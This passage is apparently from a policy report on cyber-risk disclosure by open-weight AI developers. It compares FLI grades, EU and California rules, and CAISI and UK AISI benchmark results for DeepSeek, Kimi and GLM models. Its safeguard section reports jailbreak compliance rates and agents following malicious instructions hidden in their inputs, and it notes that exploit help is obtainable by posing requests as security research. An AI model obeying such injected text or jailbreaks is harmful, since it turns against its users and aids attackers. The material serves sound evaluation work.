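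The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does record cyber risk separately. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded them in six areas. The experts graded only the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The table combines results from both indices, with the safety index's numerical scores in parentheses.

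| Developer | Capability indicators met, 2025 | Risk indicators met, 2025 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 | Cyber risk entry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Moderate risk (Muse Spark) |
| DeepSeek | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | F (0.47) | F | Not mentioned (V4) |
| Alibaba | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | D− (0.87) | F | Not mentioned (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
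| Mistral | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | F (0.33) | F | Not mentioned (Mistral Large 3) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D− (0.88) | F | CyberGym score only (GLM-5) |

The cyber entries are more useful here than the overall grades, which also depend on matters such as military contracts and whistleblower protections. The entries suggest that Alibaba and Mistral, like DeepSeek, left out cyber risk. This is consistent with an earlier check of Alibaba, in which Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) described the safety evaluation in its Qwen2.5 report as a brief test of whether the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as they knew, Alibaba had not tried to remove the model's safeguards before the test.

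The Future of Life Institute listed GLM-5's CyberGym score but judged it unrelated to risk assessment, because Z.ai had presented it as an ordinary benchmark result. By that standard, the CyberGym scores DeepSeek began publishing in July would not have changed DeepSeek's entry much either. Meta's better grade is based on Muse Spark, a closed model, so it is little evidence about Llama. The institute's reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review, so Meta's 2024 trial with Llama 3 remained unusual.

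"Not mentioned" means that the Future of Life Institute's researchers found no public information. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's questionnaire, where they could have pointed to anything the researchers had missed. The institute also could not verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

### What the EU requires

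The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act requires developers to give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models. A developer is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights.

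Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must be reproducible and at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming (simulated attacks), and studies of how much a model helps people.

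A signatory sends its full report on a model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, but much of the report can remain private. The signatory has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

Mistral signed the code, while Meta publicly refused to in July 2025. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

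Mistral's case shows how little an outsider may learn from a signature. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of cyber risk for Mistral Large 3. The public record does not show whether the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, whether Mistral sent the AI Office an assessment that it did not publish, or whether it did no assessment.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar reporting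 provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but Chae and colleagues conclude that it does not apply to most of them, because only a few closed models are known or expected to exceed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is commonly approximated as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token, would pass the EU threshold after about 34 trillion tokens and California's after about 340 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for each token, would pass the EU threshold after about 4 trillion.

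The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor guide to its cyber skill. Z.ai sharply raised GLM-5.3's cyber skill without training a new base model, and distillation can give a small model some of a larger one's skill with much less computation. A threshold based on computation is easy to check before anyone has tested a model, but it can miss a model that is good at hacking and took little computation to train.

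SB 53 also limits catastrophic cyber risk to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition resembles the industry's threshold for autonomous attacks but omits its threshold for helping novices.

### Chinese rules and voluntary frameworks

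China had no binding national rule that addressed risks from the most advanced models or told developers how to assess them, according to the Future of Life Institute's review. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public must still file details of their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments. The method for these assessments is set out in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard that is not binding in itself but that regulators refer to when judging compliance. These duties concern public services, so they do not require developers to give a cyber report to people who download a model's weights.

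The most specific cyber provision is in a draft Shanghai standard, which would ask developers to evaluate whether a model helps with malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, vulnerability exploitation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). The evaluation report would describe the methods, analyse false positives and false negatives, and include case studies as well as numbers. Such a report would contain more than most open-weight developers publish, but the draft is not binding, and adopting it as a recommended standard would not directly oblige developers to comply.

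National guidance is broader. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety tests, with particular emphasis on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It has no legal force, though companies that ignore such guidance risk losing official support.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with voluntary safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Meta has one, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published one by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they expect the government to set the rules, but this does not explain why Mistral, a French company, has not published a framework.

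### How much developers should disclose

Companies have reason to publish capability results and hold back risk results because, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues point out, good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of danger could help someone sue. Chae and colleagues report that popular models are no better documented than less popular ones, which suggests that users do not correct this imbalance. Yet users need the risk results. A business that offers an open-weight model to the public takes over filtering and monitoring it, and has to know which capabilities to guard against.

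An open-weight model may add risk even if it is behind the best closed ones. Closed models come with filters and account bans, so an attacker may get more from a slightly weaker model that has neither. The lag is also short. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year across general capabilities, and AISI later found an even shorter one in cyber. A developer might still argue that a model behind the best closed ones adds little risk, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much risk open-weight models add to what closed models already pose.

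The reply also depends on a test that the developer may not have published. DeepSeek, for example, was late to publish a CyberGym score for the V4-Pro preview. The score was weaker than the model's coding results suggested, so publishing it in April would have made the model look safer. A developer that believes its model adds little risk should usually welcome such a test.

The cost of mandatory disclosure is a more serious concern for small developers. Chae and colleagues review evidence that such disclosures can be expensive to prepare, make useful information harder to find and favour large companies. They think these problems matter less for model cards, whose readers are technically skilled, but they still propose stricter disclosure duties for more capable models than for others.

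The cost also varies greatly between tests. A developer that already runs coding agents can add a public cyber benchmark fairly cheaply, whereas a human trial needs dozens of participants. The cost of tampering tests varies even more. Casper and colleagues note that a single fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, but trying every combination of methods and settings would be prohibitively expensive. There is still no standard for how much tampering testing is enough.

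A developer can report risks thoroughly without the largest budget, as IBM shows. With Granite 3.3, an open-weight model, IBM met all five risk indicators in the transparency index and was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total. The example has limits because a small model probably has fewer dangerous skills to report, and IBM's business customers may demand more documentation.

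Once a model's weights are out, anyone can run a public benchmark on them, so withholding the score mainly delays attackers who would not have run the benchmark themselves. It also keeps the information from defenders, who have less reason than attackers to test every new model. Published scores might still help criminals choose which model to download, which is a reasonable worry about a launch post that promotes hacking skill, as Z.ai's did.

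Security is a stronger reason to withhold a test's contents than its results. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that publishing a realistic set of dangerous questions with expert answers could be a security risk, and they released their own questions about cyberattacks and weapons without answers. A developer could similarly publish its score, token budget and threshold while giving working exploits and the method for removing refusals only to a regulator. Wan, Klyman and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google already disclose how they protect their models from theft, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

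Requiring developers to publish more would not make their results trustworthy. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively, or publish impressive safety figures that have little to do with actual safety. They recommend outside audits, and checks by the sites that host models. Open weights make some of this checking easier because outsiders can test a released model without asking for access. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the researchers' way.

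## US government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI has tested several open-weight models whose developers published no cyber scores at release. President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models that September and three more Chinese models over the next ten months.

| Model | Weights released | CAISI published | Cyber tests |
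|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | CVE-Bench, Cybench |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | CVE-Bench, Cybench |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench |

All of these results came out after the model weights, too late to influence the developers' decisions to release them. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI was an exception. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July but published it on 17 July, a month after people could first download the model.

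### The 2025 evaluations

NIST announced the DeepSeek results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Two of the benchmarks measured cyber capability. Cybench is the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Meta later used for Muse Spark. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in real web applications. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it printed that model's scores beside the earlier ones:

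| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open-weight) | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 26.7% | 16.7% |

NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20%" more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, which understates the cyber gap. The table shows that the best American model solved about 80% more tasks than V3.1 on each cyber test, but only about 20% more on SWE-bench Verified. These are the two ends of the 20–80% range that Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes from the full report.

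The lead also depended on the opponent. Opus 4 beat V3.1 by 30 percentage points on CVE-Bench but by only seven on Cybench.

The most useful way to judge whether V3.1 made attackers more capable is to compare it with gpt-oss, which people could already download. V3.1 scored lower than gpt-oss on both tests, which suggests that its release added little. R1 was weaker still, and DeepSeek could have reported that in January 2025. R1's May update more than doubled its Cybench score, from 16.7% to 35.5%.

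CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench but the same on Cybench. It beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and lost to it on Cybench. An attacker targeting web applications might have gained something from K2 Thinking, but the results don't show a general advance in hacking skill among open-weight models.

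CAISI did not publish token budgets or margins of error with these scores, and referred readers to its full DeepSeek report for the methods. The margins are probably wide. If CAISI ran all 40 Cybench tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of up to about eight percentage points. The scores are then precise enough to separate GPT-5 from V3.1, but not to rank V3.1, R1-0528 and K2 Thinking.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the new benchmarks

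CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a larger and harder cyber test, its own set of 285 capture-the-flag puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond. The set has about seven times as many tasks as Cybench, so its scores are more precise.

However, the puzzles are public, and people often post solutions to such puzzles online, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

In PortBench, CAISI's held-out software engineering benchmark, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI scores each rewritten tool by the share of tests it passes, using tests the model has not seen, so a partly working tool earns partial credit. Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of the benchmark.

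On both benchmarks, the models ran in a standard agent from Inspect, a testing framework that AISI developed. Each attempt had a budget of one million "weighted tokens", a measure CAISI introduced in its 2025 DeepSeek report. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and each token of total input adds 0.02. The last term accounts for the growing history that an agent rereads at every step.

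If an agent writes 400,000 tokens, reads 600,000 tokens of new material, and has a total input of 20 million tokens including rereading, it has used 400,000 + 138,000 + 400,000 = 938,000 weighted tokens and is close to its limit.

| Measure | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (imputed) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
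| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Estimated ability, all domains | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. On the cyber tests, it tied with GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and solved fewer than half as many puzzles as GPT-5.5. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

### How the ability scale works

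The last row of the table comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

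p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its predicted probability of solving the task is 50%. The probability approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values whose predicted probabilities best match the actual results. Because the formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, CAISI can compare models tested on different sets of tasks on one scale if the sets overlap enough.

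CAISI publishes abilities on a stretched version of this scale, similar to chess ratings, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a task V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5's success rate is about 61%.

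The confidence intervals make little difference to this example. If the errors in the two ability estimates are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's predicted success rate on the first task is between 92% and 95%.

A more serious limitation is that the scale combines five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weights them equally, so cyber determines only a fifth of the result. The formula also assigns each model a single ability level, so a model with a higher rating should do better on every task. V4 Pro was rated 199 points below Opus 4.6 and scored 14 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but it scored slightly higher on all three mathematics benchmarks.

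The 93% figure is therefore a prediction for a typical task across all five domains. If GPT-5.5's advantage is larger or smaller in cyber than in the other domains, the prediction will be wrong for cyber tasks.

### Why V4 Pro's cyber score is imputed

CAISI marks V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond as "imputed from a subset of samples". It ran the model on only some of the 285 puzzles and used item response theory to estimate the score on the full set. The share of attempted puzzles that V4 Pro solved would be misleading if those puzzles were easier or harder than the rest.

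For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy, medium and hard puzzles, rated 800, 1000 and 1200. A model with an ability of 800 should solve 50% of the easy ones, 24% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones. If the tester runs only the easy and medium puzzles, the model will score about 37%. But the tester knows from other models' results how difficult the hard puzzles are, so they can predict that the model would solve 9% of them and estimate its score on the whole benchmark at 28%.

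This is a reasonable way to handle missing results, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the statistical model used. CAISI did not say how many puzzles V4 Pro attempted, why it did not run the rest, or how uncertain the 32% estimate is. It also did not say whether it estimated V4 Pro's ability from the puzzles alone or from all five domains. If it used all five, V4 Pro's strong mathematics results may have raised its cyber score.

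V4 Pro's only cyber score in the evaluation is 32%. This score supports the conclusion that V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5, since no plausible error would close a gap of 39 points, but it can't show whether V4 Pro was better or worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

### Two months behind or eight

V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on CAISI's test suite. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI inferred that two-month lag from DeepSeek's scores, while DeepSeek itself had estimated a lag of three to six months.

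Most of the difference comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It trailed by only five points on SWE-bench Verified.

DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material that resembled the public tests, which would explain its weaker results on the two non-public ones. But V4 Pro did about as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek may also have concentrated its training on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, or reported the tests that suited its model best. CAISI's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

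V4 Pro's eight-month lag comes from the pooled scale, not from cyber results alone, and CAISI did not publish a separate cyber lag for the model. It did publish one for GLM-5.2, which was shorter than that model's overall lag.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is much more informative about cyber capabilities. CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, and gave standard errors for nearly every score. The budgets for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench were the same as for V4 Pro, and ExploitBench allowed 300 messages per task. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with, among others, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders.

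| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (imputed) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models on both cyber tests. Its ExploitBench score is equivalent to three to four of the 16 capability flags per flaw. A model earns five flags just for reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw in every way the benchmark checks, so GLM-5.2 was usually far from controlling the browser.

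Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 also led on the puzzles while Mythos Preview led by a wide margin on exploits, so either could have looked like the more dangerous model on a single cyber benchmark.

CAISI was right to say only that GLM-5.2 "probably" led the open-weight models in cyber capabilities. Its results table includes only one other open-weight model, V4 Pro, which has no ExploitBench score and only an imputed score on the puzzles.

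For this assessment, CAISI fitted one ability scale to all the domains and another to cyber alone, which also used older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, on the overall scale, but in cyber it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A reader who saw only the overall scale would have overestimated how much time defenders had by about two months.

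The match with Opus 4.6 is approximate. Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond with the same token budget, about seven points more than GLM-5.2. That gap could be due to chance, but GLM-5.2 may have been somewhat further behind. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, though it placed GLM-5.2 three months further back on longer attacks.

The standard errors also need careful interpretation. Those for CTF-Archive-Diamond match the usual formula for one attempt at each of 285 puzzles. Those for ExploitBench are much smaller, although the benchmark has only 41 flaws. They match the formula for 1,968 independent results, which is the number of flags CAISI would have checked if it tested 16 flags per flaw in each of three runs.

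But flags on the same flaw are not independent, because a model that never triggers the flaw can't earn the later flags. If CAISI did calculate the errors this way, those errors understate how much the score might change with a different set of flaws, perhaps by more than half. Small differences on ExploitBench therefore mean less than they seem to. Six days after CAISI published a score of 21.4%, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the change.

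### The later assessment of GLM-5.3

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that NIST, CAISI's parent body, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months.

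The lag was about the same as for GLM-5.2, even though Z.ai's own exploit scores had risen sharply, because American models had been improving at a similar pace. Even if the lag stays constant, defenders face a growing threat because each release lets anyone with the weights attempt more advanced attacks.

The developer released GLM-5.3 with cyber scores, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. CAISI's role therefore changed from supplying a missing result to checking whether the developer's results fairly represented the model's cyber capabilities.

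### Safeguard results

CAISI also tested whether the models refused harmful requests and whether outsiders could make them act against their own users. The DeepSeek models did badly in 2025. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives an example from the older R1, which tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests.

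GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

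However, it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. The tasks do not mention a malicious purpose, so an attacker could get similar help without a jailbreak by making a request look like ordinary security research.

The result also suggests that GLM-5.2's 21.4% on ExploitBench reflects its skill and not refusals.

CAISI ran the open-weight models without any external filters, as someone hosting their own copy could. The closed models had filters, so the comparison matches what an attacker would face in each case. The tests still make the open-weight models look safer than they are, because they measured only what people can achieve by changing the prompt.

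### Objections to the method

A body that tests other developers' models can make them look weak by choosing unfavourable benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results. This protects its overall estimate for V4 Pro from such selection, though readers have to take CAISI's word for when it chose the tests. CAISI could still choose which results to show in its chart comparing DeepSeek's benchmarks with its own. It included tests on which V4 Pro trailed American models and left out those on which V4 Pro kept up, which makes the contrast look sharper than it does in the full table.

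A tester can also get poor results by running a model badly. To guard against this, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores. It reproduced both V4 Pro's and GLM-5.2's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a mathematics score for GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests after finding that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

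These checks show that the models were running properly. They are weaker evidence about cyber tests, where the model has to use tools over many steps and the agent around it matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, which also uses an agent, CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro, while DeepSeek had reported 80.6%. The gap was much smaller for Opus 4.6, for which CAISI measured 79% and DeepSeek listed 80.8%.

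CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, agents and token budgets differ. The larger drop for V4 Pro suggests that these differences may not affect all models equally. The same could be true of CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has no developer scores for comparison.

Giving every model the same agent and budget makes results comparable but does not show each model's best performance. For example, CAISI ran ExploitBench with automatic reminders, which had helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro in Lee and Brumley's tests. A skilled attacker would tune the set-up to the model, so CAISI's scores are better evidence of how models rank than of the most each could do.

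CAISI's token limit probably cut off some attempts that would have succeeded, given AISI's results with larger budgets, although the two institutes may count tokens differently. At the prices DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, the 938,000-token attempt described earlier would cost less than $3, and an attacker with a valuable target could spend hundreds of times as much.

The biggest omission is that CAISI did not test modified versions of GLM-5.2, which people can make once they have the weights. It did not try a version with the refusals removed, though this may have mattered little because GLM-5.2 did not refuse the exploit tasks anyway. The assessment also includes no version fine-tuned for hacking, which was the focus of OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 soon showed how much difference further training could make.

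CAISI reports how a model compares with others but does not set a threshold for unacceptable risk, so readers must decide whether an open-weight model at the level of Opus 4.6 is too dangerous to release.

### Possible national interest

CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for the AI industry and belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American AI companies. The political framing was most obvious in September 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the DeepSeek report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* says the plan he was promoting encourages friendly countries to adopt American technology. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government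 report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI".

In his statement, Lutnick treated weak performance as a reason to avoid DeepSeek. That may be right for a customer, but low cyber scores also meant that attackers gained less from the weights, which was good news for anyone worried about misuse.

Some of CAISI's choices in 2025 also favoured American models. It announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but Cybernews points out that it based this on comparing V3.1 with a single small model, GPT-5-mini. CAISI defended the choice by saying the two performed similarly. It also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but NIST's announcement mentions no equivalent test for American government narratives.

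The later evaluations are harder to dismiss as promotion of American models because they include findings that favor Chinese ones. CAISI listed among its key findings that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and lagged less in cyber than overall.

Outside results also give some protection against bias. UK AISI's finding on narrow cyber tasks supports CAISI's placement of GLM-5.2, although the two institutes work together and their governments are allies. Epoch AI provides a more independent check. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months, compared with CAISI's estimate of four. CAISI would have had reason to report a longer lag if it had wanted to exaggerate the American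 lead. But a government that wants to justify restrictions on Chinese AI might prefer a shorter lag, so CAISI's lower estimate cannot prove that it is neutral.

The scores are easier to trust than officials' claims about them. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2 and run it on the public benchmarks CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. The closed models are harder to check because CAISI tested their cyber capability on versions with the outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. An outsider who reproduced GLM-5.2's score could still be unable to confirm the size of the American lead.

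## UK government tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI tested open-weight models on hacking puzzles and on exploits for one program. The UK's AISI also has models attack a simulated company network, which requires combining many skills over a long run. In July 2026, AISI published results from both kinds of test for GLM-5.2 and the preview of DeepSeek V4-Pro, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

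### Narrow tasks and a network attack

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests one kind of skill in a self-contained set-up. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking web applications, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks in the July study so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

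| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Leading models could manage only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025, according to UK AISI.

Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit is deliberately low because the best closed models would otherwise solve too many of the tasks for AISI to measure the longest task they can handle. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. The limit makes models look weaker than they are, but it doesn't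 seem to affect the estimated lag. When AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the model starts with access to the network but no login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database.

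AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and counted the steps it completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent, which was fairly simple. It used a standard loop of reasoning and action with common hacking tools, and condensed the history of long runs so that the model could continue.

### How far behind the two models were

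AISI looked for the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one and counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

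AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, which describes GLM-5.2 well. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber capability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then made no further progress.

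The range is too generous to V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and, by AISI's account, not among the leading cyber models, so V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind the leaders on that test. Which model V4-Pro matched on the narrow tasks is also open to interpretation. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was about eight months older than V4-Pro.

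AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the range of six to ten months it reported for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it published that earlier result without naming the models or giving their scores. The two ranges overlap, and the new one covers only two models, which AISI chose because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model at the time. If the 2025 tests included weaker models, some of the apparent narrowing could come from the choice of models. Barry later estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but used a different method, so that estimate doesn't settle the trend either.

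A lag in months also does not show how much weaker the lagging model is. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. It measured length by the time an expert would need. On that trend, a four-month lag means the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times as long (2^(L/4.7) for a lag of L months).

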